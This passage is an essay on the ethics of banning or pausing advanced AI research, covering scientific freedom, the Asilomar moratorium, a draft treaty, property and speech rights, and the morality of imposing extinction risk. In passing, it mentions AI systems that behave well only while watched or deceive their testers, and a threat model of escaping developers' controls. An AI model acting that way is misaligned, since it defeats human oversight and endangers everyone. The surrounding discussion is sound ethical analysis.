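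Stich thinks that a rule against research that might yield dangerous knowledge would stop nearly all research, because nobody can tell in advance where such knowledge will come from. Genetic engineering became possible through work on restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular places and which most biologists had considered dull and unimportant. He also finds it odd to trust governments to suppress a discovery if we don't trust them to prevent its misuse. This point seems weaker for AI. It is easier to watch a few large laboratories than everyone who might later copy a finished system, and people who fear superintelligence expect it to do harm even if nobody misuses it.

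### Why inquiry should be free at all

Bayertz (2006) remarks in *Three Arguments For Scientific Freedom* that people usually take scientific freedom for granted and have seldom tried to justify it systematically. The justification matters here because some justifications make free inquiry a constraint on the pursuit of good outcomes, while others make it one good to be weighed among many.

In *Scientific freedom* (2010), the philosopher Torsten Wilholt reconstructs two arguments for freedom of research. The first is that science works more efficiently if researchers choose their own projects. No ministry knows which line of work will succeed, so it is better for different people to try different ones. The second, political argument is that citizens rely on scientific knowledge to decide what they want from their government, so the people who produce that knowledge should be independent of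 the powerful.

Both arguments defend freedom by its results, so a consequentialist could accept either. Wilholt holds in *Die Freiheit der Forschung* that knowledge has no value in itself, but that free research serves goods so important that we should never give it up lightly. On this view, the freedom to do research is a weighty interest rather than a constraint.

The argument from efficiency is a weak defense of AI researchers' freedom, since people who want AI to advance more slowly won't be persuaded by hearing that freedom speeds it up. The political argument is more serious. If only officials and a few licensed laboratories could study advanced AI, voters would have to rely on them to learn whether the ban was still necessary. That is a good reason to keep research on the dangers of AI open to outsiders, but hardly a reason to let everyone train larger systems.

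Treating free inquiry as a constraint requires a justification that doesn't depend on results, and the obvious one is respect for people's minds. A government that tells people what they may think about treats them as unfit to reason for themselves, and that would be wrong even if it did some good. But this is a much stronger argument for protecting thinking, arguing and teaching than for protecting experiments, because a right to think for yourself doesn't include a right to run a data center.

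Carl Cohen, another philosopher who wrote about the recombinant DNA dispute, proposed a compromise in *When May Research Be Stopped?* (1977). According to Stich, Cohen would protect free inquiry until the expected harm of allowing it exceeded the good by a certain amount, and judge by outcomes after that. Research should therefore continue if a ban would do only slightly more good than harm, but a ban is right if it would do enormously more good. On this view researchers have a claim stronger than an ordinary interest, because it can rule out a ban that has the better expected outcome, though probably not one that removes several percentage points of risk to everybody.

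German law is broadly similar. The constitution guarantees the freedom of science without listing any exceptions, yet *Die äußeren und inneren Grenzen der Wissenschaftsfreiheit* (2018) calls it obvious that this freedom has limits. Banning a particular research project still restricts that freedom and must be justified, as Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin explains, so researchers don't have to prove that their work is worth allowing.

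### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

The best-known case of scientists halting their own research began in the summer of 1973, when about 140 molecular biologists met in New Hampshire and heard about a method for joining DNA from any two organisms. Time's *Doomsday* reports that they voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and to make their concern public in a letter to the journal *Science*. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* recounts that the two scientists who wrote to the Academy warned that the new molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers. Paul Berg of Stanford, who led the Academy's committee, had already dropped his plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

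In July 1974 Berg's committee asked biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and using bacteria to copy DNA from animal viruses. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* notes that the request covered only a limited number of experiments and was to last until scientists knew more. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work under safety rules. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

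The biologists stopped because of what their experiments might release rather than what they might discover. They also stopped voluntarily, so it would be odd to say the moratorium wronged them. A closer parallel to a restriction on AI came in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of ordinary citizens heard evidence for several months, and the city then let the work continue with extra precautions.

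Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists will sometimes accept prohibitions on their own work, but it is weak evidence about AI. The biologists gave up two kinds of experiment for seven months and carried on with the rest of their work, and hardly any of them had a fortune at stake. A halt to research on more capable AI might last decades and would end many careers.

The biologists could also test the danger one step at a time. Stich points out that an epidemic could happen only if somebody made a dangerous bacterium and it then escaped, survived outside the laboratory and competed successfully with other microbes. Scientists could measure the chances of escape and survival. If each was one in a thousand, the chance of an epidemic could be no higher than one in a million, however much the experts disagreed about the other two steps.

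Nobody can yet put such a ceiling on the danger from superintelligence. The comparable steps would be that the system has harmful aims, gets past its developers' controls and then defeats everyone else. But a system that recognises tests may behave well only while watched, so passing them proves little about either of the first two steps. An engineered bacterium was also dangerous mainly if it escaped by accident, whereas AI companies intend to put their systems to use in the world. Sinsheimer's greatest worry, that people may be unable to undo a mistake that can copy itself, still applies to both cases.

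### What the draft treaty would forbid

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would restrict four kinds of research:

- ways of training general-purpose AI that would make it much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading training across many sites, or of designing it to slip under the legal limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

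An international body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must forbid. No one could fund, teach or publish the forbidden kind. Scientists who came across a forbidden result by accident could report it through a secure channel. Officials could interview people who used to work in the field and track their employment. The penalties would have to be heavy enough to deter, and a footnote raises the possibility of treating a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence as guilty of a crime against humanity. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

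Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it unavoidable here because the computation needed to reach a given level of AI falls to about a third every year. A system that takes 10^26 operations to train today, a hundred times the treaty's limit, would take fewer than 10^24 in a little over four years, and governments could then approve it. After eight and a half years it would take fewer than 10^22, and nobody would need approval. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to inspect home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

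They also worry about sudden discoveries, because these would give little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than the current one.

Their reasoning also contains a decent moral argument. A research ban would fall mainly on the 5,000 or so researchers at the leading companies, and perhaps on the 70,000 people who attend the main conferences, while inspecting home computers would intrude on nearly everybody. But if the ban infringes a researcher's rights, she can fairly reply that the small number of people affected doesn't weaken her complaint.

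She would also find it hard to know what she was allowed to do. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a way to translate between languages, which looks like the kind of specific application the draft permits. As with restriction enzymes, its wider importance became clear only later. Under the draft, officials would answer researchers' questions about what was permitted, but they could also change the rules, so they might forbid a project on which a scientist had already spent five years.

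### Publishing an idea or handing out a tool

A researcher who publishes a better training method is like someone who publishes a map of the back road to a closed bridge. She harms nobody herself, but she makes it easier for other people to do something dangerous.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who defended a strong right of free expression in the 1970s, thought it did not cover such cases. He imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how to make nerve gas from petrol, table salt and urine. Scanlon held that the state may stop the inventor from handing out the recipe, just as it may stop him from handing out samples of the gas, because both give people the means to do harm. But he thought the state may not silence someone merely because her arguments might persuade people to do harm, since they can judge her reasons for themselves.

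A detailed method for training a far more capable AI seems closer to the recipe. An essay arguing that humanity should build superintelligence is plainly an argument, and if any law about speech breaks a constraint, a law against that essay would. Under the draft, governments must not "encourage" forbidden research. A government that applied the same rule to its citizens could ban the essay as well as the method.

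American courts have faced the related problem of how to treat computer programs, which both express ideas and make machines do things. In the 1990s the US government controlled the export of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion for a rehearing, but the government relaxed its rules before the case went further. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

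The protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine, had posted a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Such a law must serve a substantial purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary, but it doesn't have to pass the far stricter test for laws that censor opinions.

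If judges reasoned the same way about AI, a limit on training runs would hardly concern speech. They might uphold a ban on publishing training code as a limit on what the code does, but a ban on publishing a paper that explains a new method to other scientists would be much harder to defend.

Scher and colleagues look for a precedent in American nuclear law, which makes information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government used this law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom, but wrongly letting it publish might help to cause a nuclear war, and the people killed would lose press freedom along with their lives. Some months later other people published similar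 information, the government dropped the case, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the law was constitutional.

*The Progressive* then printed the article, and no disaster followed. The judge may still have been right, since he had to decide on the risk as he saw it. But his reasoning would justify censoring almost anything that an official could connect, however tenuously, to a large enough catastrophe. That is a reason to demand more evidence for a ban on publication than for a cap on computing power.

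### Owners, companies and customers

Computer owners have a more familiar complaint, that the restrictions infringe their right to use their own property. Under the draft treaty, inspectors at monitored facilities could limit how fast an owner's chips ran, and the owner would have to switch the chips off if inspectors couldn't verify what they were doing. The usual argument for this right is that people can't carry out their own plans unless they control some things that others may not take or interfere with.

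The right to use one's property never included using it to harm others. Nozick, a strong defender of property rights, remarked that owning a knife lets me leave it wherever I like, except in your chest. Someone who wants to use her chips to build a superintelligence that may kill people can't rely on ownership alone. A firm that wants to train a large but harmless system has a better case against a cap on computing power, since the cap applies to its system only because computation is easy to measure. But the firm loses only one use of its property, and a government could largely compensate it with money, which it could never do for the young man whose heart the surgeon takes.

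Montana turned the owners' claim into law in April 2025, when its governor signed the Right to Compute Act. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports such laws, calls it the first of its kind in the world. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a right to own and use computers from the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. State and local governments may limit lawful uses only by measures "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means.

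Preventing extinction must be a compelling interest if anything is. The rest of the test would be harder to meet. Supporters of a ban would have to show that it was necessary, and they disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. A ban on superintelligence is at least narrow, unlike a low cap on computation. The Act doesn't override federal law, so it would not block the Sanders bill. It is more useful as a statement of how strong the owners' right might be. Such a right would rule out careless restrictions but not necessary ones.

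Companies and their customers can also argue that outsiders should leave their agreements alone. But freedom of contract rests on consent, which covers only the people who give it. If I pay you to burn the leaves in my garden, our agreement doesn't bind the neighbour whose house might catch fire. Freedom of contract is therefore a poor objection to a government that is protecting third parties, though it is a good one when a government bans a product because it thinks the buyers are foolish. Companies that invested billions under the old rules may deserve fair notice, or perhaps compensation. Under the draft treaty, their customers could keep the AI systems they already use, and nobody has a right to buy something that doesn't exist yet.

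### People who die waiting

Suppose a woman has a disease that will kill her in ten years, and an AI company would have found a cure in nine. The government bans the research the company needed, and she dies. Her complaint is much more serious than the researchers' or the owners', because she loses her life. But a right to life is normally a right not to be killed, rather than a right to everything you need to stay alive. So it matters whether the government has done something to her or has only failed to help.

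One answer is that the company has withheld a benefit. She never had the cure, and the company never owed it to her. If it had run out of money or switched to another product, nobody would say that it had killed her. Hans Jonas took a similar view of medical progress in a 1969 essay on experiments with human subjects. He thought that our descendants have a right to inherit a planet we haven't plundered, but no right to miracle cures, and that we don't wrong them if arthritis is still incurable in their time.

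The other answer is that the government has blocked a rescue. If you are about to throw a rope to a drowning man and I hold your arms, I do something much closer to killing him than if I had only failed to throw a rope myself. The company was willing to look for the cure, and the government used force to stop it. A company that gives up the search to make another product is different, because nobody forced it to stop.

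A US federal appeals court rejected a similar complaint in 2007. The Abigail Alliance had argued that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to buy experimental drugs that the government had not yet approved, relying partly on an old legal rule against interfering with rescues. The court disagreed, partly because nobody had yet shown that the drugs were safe and effective, though two judges dissented. The patients had a stronger case than the woman, since their drugs already existed and would have endangered only the people who chose to take them, so someone can think that the patients should have won and that she should lose.

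Stich doubts that the distinction between harming and not helping can settle such cases. Harming someone means making her worse off than she would have been in the normal course of events, and he sees no obvious way to decide what is normal. If research would normally continue, a ban harms the people the research would have saved. If research would normally not take place, a ban harms nobody, but allowing the research harms the people it kills.

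The size of the AI research industry doesn't give it a right to continue. A factory that has polluted a river for twenty years doesn't thereby gain a right to go on, and the people who depend on its products can't demand that it should. Whether restricting research wrongs the people it might save depends more on whether the researchers are entitled to use these means. Suppose an ambulance driver can reach the hospital in time only by driving through a crowded playground. If the police stop him, the patient dies, but they don't wrong the patient, because the driver had no right to save him by running over children. The police couldn't give that justification if the playground were empty.

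A ban that exempted drug research would block fewer rescues. The exemptions in the draft treaty might well have let the company look for the woman's cure with a narrower system. A government that refused to exempt such work without a good reason would be blocking a rescue that endangers no one, like stopping the ambulance at an empty playground. If such work is exempt, her complaint covers only cures that can't be found without the most advanced AI. The strength of that complaint depends on whether the developers of that AI may expose everyone else to the danger.

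## Whether building dangerous AI wrongs the people it endangers

When the police stop an ambulance driver from crossing a crowded playground, they don't have to show that stopping him saves the most lives. He was about to do something to the children that he had no right to do, and that is reason enough. If building superintelligence wrongs everyone it endangers, a government could defend a ban in the same way:

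1. Exposing people to a serious risk of death wrongs them unless they consent or get an adequate benefit in return.
2. Anyone who builds superintelligence now exposes everybody to such a risk.
3. A government may use proportionate force to stop people from wronging others.
4. So it may use proportionate force to stop anyone from building superintelligence now.

A deontologist's constraints could be her reason for accepting this argument. It doesn't depend on how many people might live in the next billion years, or on whether the ban has a better outcome than every alternative.

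### The taxi and the operating table

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to rise for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would obviously say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5.

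Häggström notes three differences: nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new AI system, the potential harms and benefits are both far larger, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three make Altman's duty to hold back even stronger than the driver's. That seems right about asking, but less clear about the other two. The unknown probability could be well below 1%, and a cure for cancer is worth more than saving five minutes. You might tell the driver to jump if one of your relatives were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge.

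Bostrom prefers to compare superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since it might cure the diseases that will kill most people now alive. Such a patient could sensibly accept a much bigger risk than 1%. But the patient has the illness, would benefit from the cure, and consents to the operation. A company that builds superintelligence puts eight billion people at risk, from those with weeks to live to healthy children, and has asked hardly any of them. Even if everyone who was dying agreed, their consent would not permit the company to risk anyone else's life.

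Doctors may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would die before she woke up. This exception doesn't cover building dangerous AI, because people can be asked whether they accept the risk, and there is time to ask them. The developers would die with everyone else in a catastrophe, which suggests they are sincere, but sharing a risk doesn't entitle them to impose it on others, just as a taxi driver may not endanger a passenger without consent merely because he is in the car too.

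### Eight billion signatures

Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, rather than the consent of every individual. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop any project that affects a great many people, and nobody could have built much of the technology that made the world rich. But as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out, individuals who can't opt out have hardly given informed consent. Häggström thinks companies would need collective consent even if superintelligence turned out to be safe, because it would transform everybody's work and life.

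Such elections would be much better than letting a few executives decide. But suppose the taxi driver takes a vote, and two of the three passengers want to jump. Most of us would think the third could still insist on getting out first. We let majorities approve motorways that will foreseeably kill some of the people who voted against them, so a vote may justify imposing a small risk of death but not a large one. An American election would also consult only about 4% of the people put at risk.

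### Small risks and large ones

McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the ordinary view that some risks require the consent of the person exposed and others don't. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs them even if the gun doesn't fire. But if every imposed risk wronged somebody, nobody could drive to work without wronging the pedestrians they might kill. People who impose risks have rights too, as Steigleder (2012) emphasises in *Risk and Rights*, and a ban on ever endangering anybody would rule out most of what they ordinarily do.

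The philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk takes away safe options, so the stranger loses something even if the gun doesn't fire and she never finds out. If I lay traps on your lawn, you can no longer cross it safely, even if you never step on one. A danger to all of humanity leaves people no safe option, since they can't move anywhere to avoid it.

A utilitarian doesn't need a right against risk. According to *Risk Ethics*, she sees no moral difference between taking a risk yourself for some advantage and exposing someone else to it for the same advantage. Anyone who does see a difference has to say which risks violate the right. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, the philosopher Sune Holm considers two answers: that only risks above some threshold violate it, or that every imposed risk infringes it but people may sometimes impose one if they pay compensation.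 He finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the right can't be defended without a good account of the threshold.

Nobody has found an exact threshold for extinction, but some figures are clearly too low or too high. Häggström would ignore a probability of 10^-30, because he probably runs a bigger risk of starting a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is

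8 × 10^9 people × 10^-6 = 8,000,

which he thinks is a lot for a single product. He won't condemn the product on that basis alone, because of the problems with multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a much higher figure. By Häggström's account, he wouldn't halt AI development for a risk of extinction below 2%, since advanced AI might save us from other dangers. Aaronson calls this limit his "Faust parameter". It amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

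But Faust bargained with his own soul, while AI developers put other people at risk. Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2% risk doesn't show that he may impose it on people who would accept only 0.1%. Häggström points out that the risks also accumulate. If companies allowed themselves a 2% risk of extinction for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, because the chance of surviving them all would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

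The limit must also depend on how many people could die. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, imagine a button that brings you a modest benefit but might kill one person, with a probability just low enough to ignore. If you then learn that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability, you should clearly reconsider pressing it. A chance of death that a driver may impose on a pedestrian could therefore be far too high to impose on humanity.

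### Paying for the risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether other people may cross the boundary that our rights draw around us if they compensate us, or must never cross it. Full compensation, in his sense, leaves us no worse off than if they had never acted. The philosopher Endörfer thinks compensation is likely to be an important part of any compromise over activities that are very beneficial but sometimes harm people, because banning them would mean losing those benefits.

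Developers could not compensate people for an extinction afterwards, as they could for a broken window, because nothing could fully compensate a person for her own death and nobody would be left to pay or be paid. They could only pay in advance. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which makes a 5% risk of death worth $500,000. Paying that to eight billion people would take $4 quadrillion, more than thirty times what the world produces in a year. Even this is probably too little, because the regulators' figure comes from choices about tiny risks, and most people would want far more to accept a 5% risk of dying.

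In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, the philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to risk reparable harm on a scale that nobody could realistically repair. An engineer, for example, should not risk destroying more homes than the country could rebuild. Extinction could not be repaired at all, but neither can a single death on the road, so irreparability alone can't distinguish building dangerous AI from driving.

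Hansson proposes a more promising test, which allows exposing someone to a risk if this belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Roads roughly pass this test. About 100 Americans die on them every day, or one in nine thousand each year, but nearly everybody drives or depends on people who do, so we impose similar risks on each other and we all benefit. By contrast, a few thousand AI researchers may be endangering eight billion people who couldn't impose a comparable risk in return. A farmer in Malawi has no say in their work and no guarantee of a share in its benefits. AI companies could weaken her objection by promising her a fair share, but she might still ask why they couldn't wait until the risk was lower.

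### Prospects beforehand and complaints afterwards

T. M. Scanlon, who gave the earlier example of the nerve gas recipe, also developed contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so a million people with mild headaches can't combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about when to assess the complaints. Some consider each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while others consider how people actually fare and give the most weight to those who end up worst off.

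Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of giving each of us twenty extra years of life. Waiting ten years would reduce the chance of killing everyone to 1%. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each person otherwise lives exactly as long as expected.

| | Aged 20 | Aged 40 | Aged 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years left if nobody ever builds it | 60 | 40 | 8 |
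| Expected years if somebody builds it now | 76 | 57 | 26.6 |
| Expected years if somebody builds it in ten years | 79.3 | 59.5 | 8 |

If the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, everyone has better prospects if somebody builds it now. The 40-year-old's expected years are 0.95 × 60 = 57 instead of 40, and she would still gain at any risk below one in three. Nobody can reasonably object, then, if objections are judged by people's prospects. But if superintelligence kills everyone, the 20-year-old loses sixty years, whereas if nobody builds it, the worst complaint anyone can have is about missing twenty extra years. The 20-year-old can therefore reject the principle that let the company go ahead if objections are judged by the complaints of those who end up losing.

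The second method judges by actual losses, so it gives her loss of sixty years the same weight whether the chance of it was 5% or 10^-30. Holm argues in *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) that this method is still viable, but he has to answer the objection that it would prohibit many valuable activities that seem permissible.

An obvious repair is to multiply each complaint by the probability that somebody will have it. This changes almost nothing for a vaccine that kills one person in a million, because if eight billion people take it, some of them are virtually certain to die. But superintelligence in this example kills everybody or nobody, so the chance that anyone loses sixty years is only 5%. The 20-year-old's complaint about being killed shrinks to 0.05 × 60 = 3 years, while her complaint about missing the twenty extra years if nobody builds it shrinks only to 0.95 × 20 = 19. The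 company may then build it under both methods.

A contractualist who finds a 5% risk unacceptable therefore does better to ask why the company didn't wait. Waiting would give the 20-year-old another 3.3 expected years but take 18.6 from the 80-year-old, so the older woman's complaint would prevail if only size mattered. But by going ahead, the company would expose the younger woman to a risk of being killed, while by waiting it would only fail to rescue the older one. If killing is harder to justify than failing to rescue, the younger woman's complaint might count for more, though each year she lost would have to count nearly six times as much for her complaint to prevail.

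Some philosophers deny that improving everyone's prospects is enough to make an act permissible. In a case from Frances Kamm, a town considers buying an ambulance whose computer prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when braking would kill more people on board. Every resident would be safer with it, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* discusses a case that supports the opposite view. A trolley is heading for two suitcases, each with a person inside, and a third person is in a suitcase on a footbridge above. Nobody knows who is in which. Pushing the third suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside but stop the trolley, cutting each person's chance of death from two thirds to one third. All three would therefore want you to push.

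The suitcase example makes it hard to insist on a constraint when everyone it protects would rather you broke it. But the example does little to justify an AI company's actions, because many of the people the company endangers would refuse the trade-off.

### Who has to prove that the risk is real

All this assumes that somebody is imposing a serious risk, which sceptics deny. Häggström thinks the current risk is well into double digits in percent, and that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. He doubts that their tests can show this, since a system may deceive its testers.

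He sees a precedent in the Manhattan Project. Some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and concluded in a 1946 report that this was very unlikely, but they still recommended more work. By then the project had already tested its bomb. OpenAI similarly concluded in its technical report on GPT-4 that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own. It called for further research but released the model anyway. The atmosphere didn't burn and GPT-4 didn't take over, but it may still have been wrong to take those risks.

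If developers always had to prove their work safe, anyone could stop any project by imagining a disaster. Requiring proof is much fairer when the developers already think the danger is substantial. A driver who puts the chance of a fatal crash at 10% can hardly require his passengers to prove the danger. Amodei is in roughly that position, since he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe, including outcomes short of extinction, at 10% to 25%. A company whose staff honestly thought the danger was one in a billion would have a better case for continuing until someone produced evidence of greater danger.

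### Companies that expect to make things safer

Many developers reply that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it is better for someone careful to do it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 12% if a careful company stays out of the race and 10% if it joins. Joining then improves everyone's prospects, so the company can reasonably question whether it has wronged anyone.

MacAskill and Mogensen challenge part of this reply with an example. A dictator wants to buy weapons from you to murder civilians, and if you refuse, a less scrupulous trader will sell him the same ones. Most people think you should still refuse, so it isn't enough to say that someone else would do it. But the careful company claims to make the outcome better, while the arms trader makes no difference. A closer comparison is a trader who sells the dictator guns that he secretly knows will jam half the time, and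 that trader is harder to condemn.

Much therefore depends on whether the company actually reduces the danger. Häggström recalls that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. People who distrusted DeepMind helped start OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led others to found Anthropic and xAI. Each new company may have been sincere, but together they turned one project into a race. Sincerity doesn't remove the wrong, either. A surgeon who misreads an X-ray and operates on a healthy patient without her consent has wronged her, even if he meant to help.

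Even if the company is right, its excuse may justify only a refusal to stop alone. It is no objection to a law or treaty that stops everybody, because the reckless rival it wants to beat would have to stop too.

A company also can't excuse itself by saying that it adds only a little to the danger. If five companies each add one percentage point to the chance that AI kills everyone, each adds eighty million expected deaths, about as many people as the Second World War killed. The risk added by the other four doesn't excuse any of them, just as a member of a firing squad isn't excused because others fired too.

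### People who work at AI companies

Suppose the 5,000 or so researchers at the leading companies together add five percentage points to the risk. Divided equally, that is 80,000 expected deaths per researcher. But a researcher who resigns doesn't prevent 80,000 deaths, since her employer will probably replace her. The arms trader case suggests that being replaceable doesn't fully excuse her, though it does make her less responsible than an executive who could stop the project.

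What she works on also matters. Someone who studies how to detect deception in AI systems may reduce the danger, although her results can also help her employer sell those systems. Work that makes training more efficient is harder to justify. Someone who does it can appeal to the careful company's excuse, but she should ask herself whether she would believe it if a competitor had offered her the job.

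Critics sometimes compare AI companies with tobacco companies, and argue that AI could kill a thousand times as many people as smoking does each year. The comparison seems unfair to most employees, because tobacco executives knew that their product killed people, whereas many AI researchers sincerely believe theirs won't. But ignorance is a poor excuse if they didn't want to look into the risk. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, so their staff can't say that nobody warned them. An employee who has never seriously considered the arguments is at most negligent, not malicious, which affects how much force anyone may use to stop her.

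### Whether the constraint would forbid everything

MacAskill and Mogensen's main argument threatens the whole idea of a constraint on causing harm. They imagine a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll them, you get a dollar, and depending on the result they either save a life or kill somebody. Most deontologists would say that you may not roll, because saving one person doesn't make up for killing another. But a trip to the supermarket, they argue, is much the same:

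1. Like helping the old man across the road, the trip slightly delays other drivers and so changes who is born.
2. Those people and their descendants will cause some deaths and prevent others, and you have no reason to expect more of one than of the other.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to bring about equal benefits, and stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm.
4. If you stay at home and do nothing, you merely allow whatever happens.
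5. So you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life.

They don't believe the conclusion and offer it as a reason to doubt the third step. A developer could use it against a ban, which would also change who is born. If a constraint stops the company from building, it apparently also stops Parliament from passing Sobel's bill.

MacAskill and Mogensen suggest that a deontologist could escape the paralysis argument by devoting her life to improving the very long-term future, since the benefits might then outweigh the harms. This would permit a ban intended to prevent extinction, but it would also permit a company to build superintelligence if that improved the long-term future enough. It also makes morality extremely demanding and again depends on the enormous numbers in Bostrom's calculations. The essay *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* objects that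 the escape doesn't work, because by the same reasoning anyone who helps humanity survive causes all the harm that people will do to each other in the extra centuries.

The essay also points out that having a child sets off the same sort of unforeseeable harms and benefits, and few deontologists think that is wrong. The rest must think either that the benefits are large enough to compensate for the harms or that we don't cause the harms in the sense that matters. A reader's comment on the essay develops the second idea by contrasting carbon emissions, which cause floods by making extreme rain more likely, with a trip to the supermarket, which changes who has fatal accidents without making them more likely.

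MacAskill and Mogensen would probably answer with another of their cases, in which you press a button on a machine that nobody understands, and a man in the front row dies. You have killed him even though you have no idea how. But you knew that pressing the button would kill him, whereas you have no reason to think that shopping makes any particular person's death more likely. The company and Parliament differ in the same way. If Amodei's estimate is even roughly right, building superintelligence makes everybody's death more likely in a way that people can describe in advance. As far as anyone can tell, a ban's effects on who is born don't raise anyone's risk of death, though its foreseeable effects, such as slower medical research, still count against it.

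### Stopping people before they do harm

If the taxi driver accelerates towards the gap, you may grab the handbrake before the car is in the air. McCarthy thinks it is sometimes permissible to harm someone to prevent her from imposing a risk on others. Nozick discusses people who insist on punishing wrongdoers themselves instead of leaving it to a protection agency, and who might injure or kill someone innocent. He argues that if a mistake is likely enough, the agency may stop such a person until it has checked, and doesn't have to wait until the harm is done. This supports a pause until developers can show their systems are safe more than it supports a permanent ban.

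Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they stop. If we forbid an epileptic to drive, we should make up for the disadvantage, because almost everyone else drives. We owe nothing to someone we stop from playing Russian roulette on other people or using an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, because these aren't a normal part of life. By this standard, a company could claim no compensation for a ban on superintelligence, but people who had to give up ordinary uses of their computers might. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's larger attempt to justify a state fails at every step. Someone who agrees can still hold that an endangered person may stop the danger herself, but needs another account of why officials may do it for her.

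Governments may even have a duty to intervene. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the right to life in international human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. Lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle requires, and it also gives some reason for caution about restrictions that could themselves cause irreversible harm.

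The argument from wrongdoing covers only people who impose a serious risk. It supports stopping a company from building superintelligence, but not stopping a hospital from training a harmless system that exceeds a cap on computing power. To justify applying the cap to the hospital too, a government would have to show that it couldn't stop the dangerous projects otherwise.

Outcomes also affect whether force is proportionate. Suppose a ban stopped one careful company and handed the lead to a reckless one, raising the risk of extinction from 10% to 12%. The government would have prevented the careful company from wronging anyone, but the people it meant to protect would be in more danger, and they could reasonably complain about the ban.

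## Whether a large enough catastrophe overrides a constraint

Licences and caps on computing power probably break no serious constraint, but a government desperate to stop superintelligence might go much further, jailing people for writing essays in favour of building it or convicting an innocent engineer to frighten other engineers. Even if a judge may not convict an innocent man to save ten people from a riot, that doesn't settle whether she may do it to save eight billion.

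### Constraints without exceptions

Absolutists hold that it is always wrong to break certain constraints. Kant gave the most notorious example in a 1797 essay, where he held that you may not lie even to a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether the friend he means to kill is at home. He added that you can't be sure a lie would help, since your friend may have slipped out and the murderer may run into him after leaving. By Kant's rule, a minister may not exaggerate the results of a safety test to get an AI treaty through Parliament, even if the treaty would save everyone.

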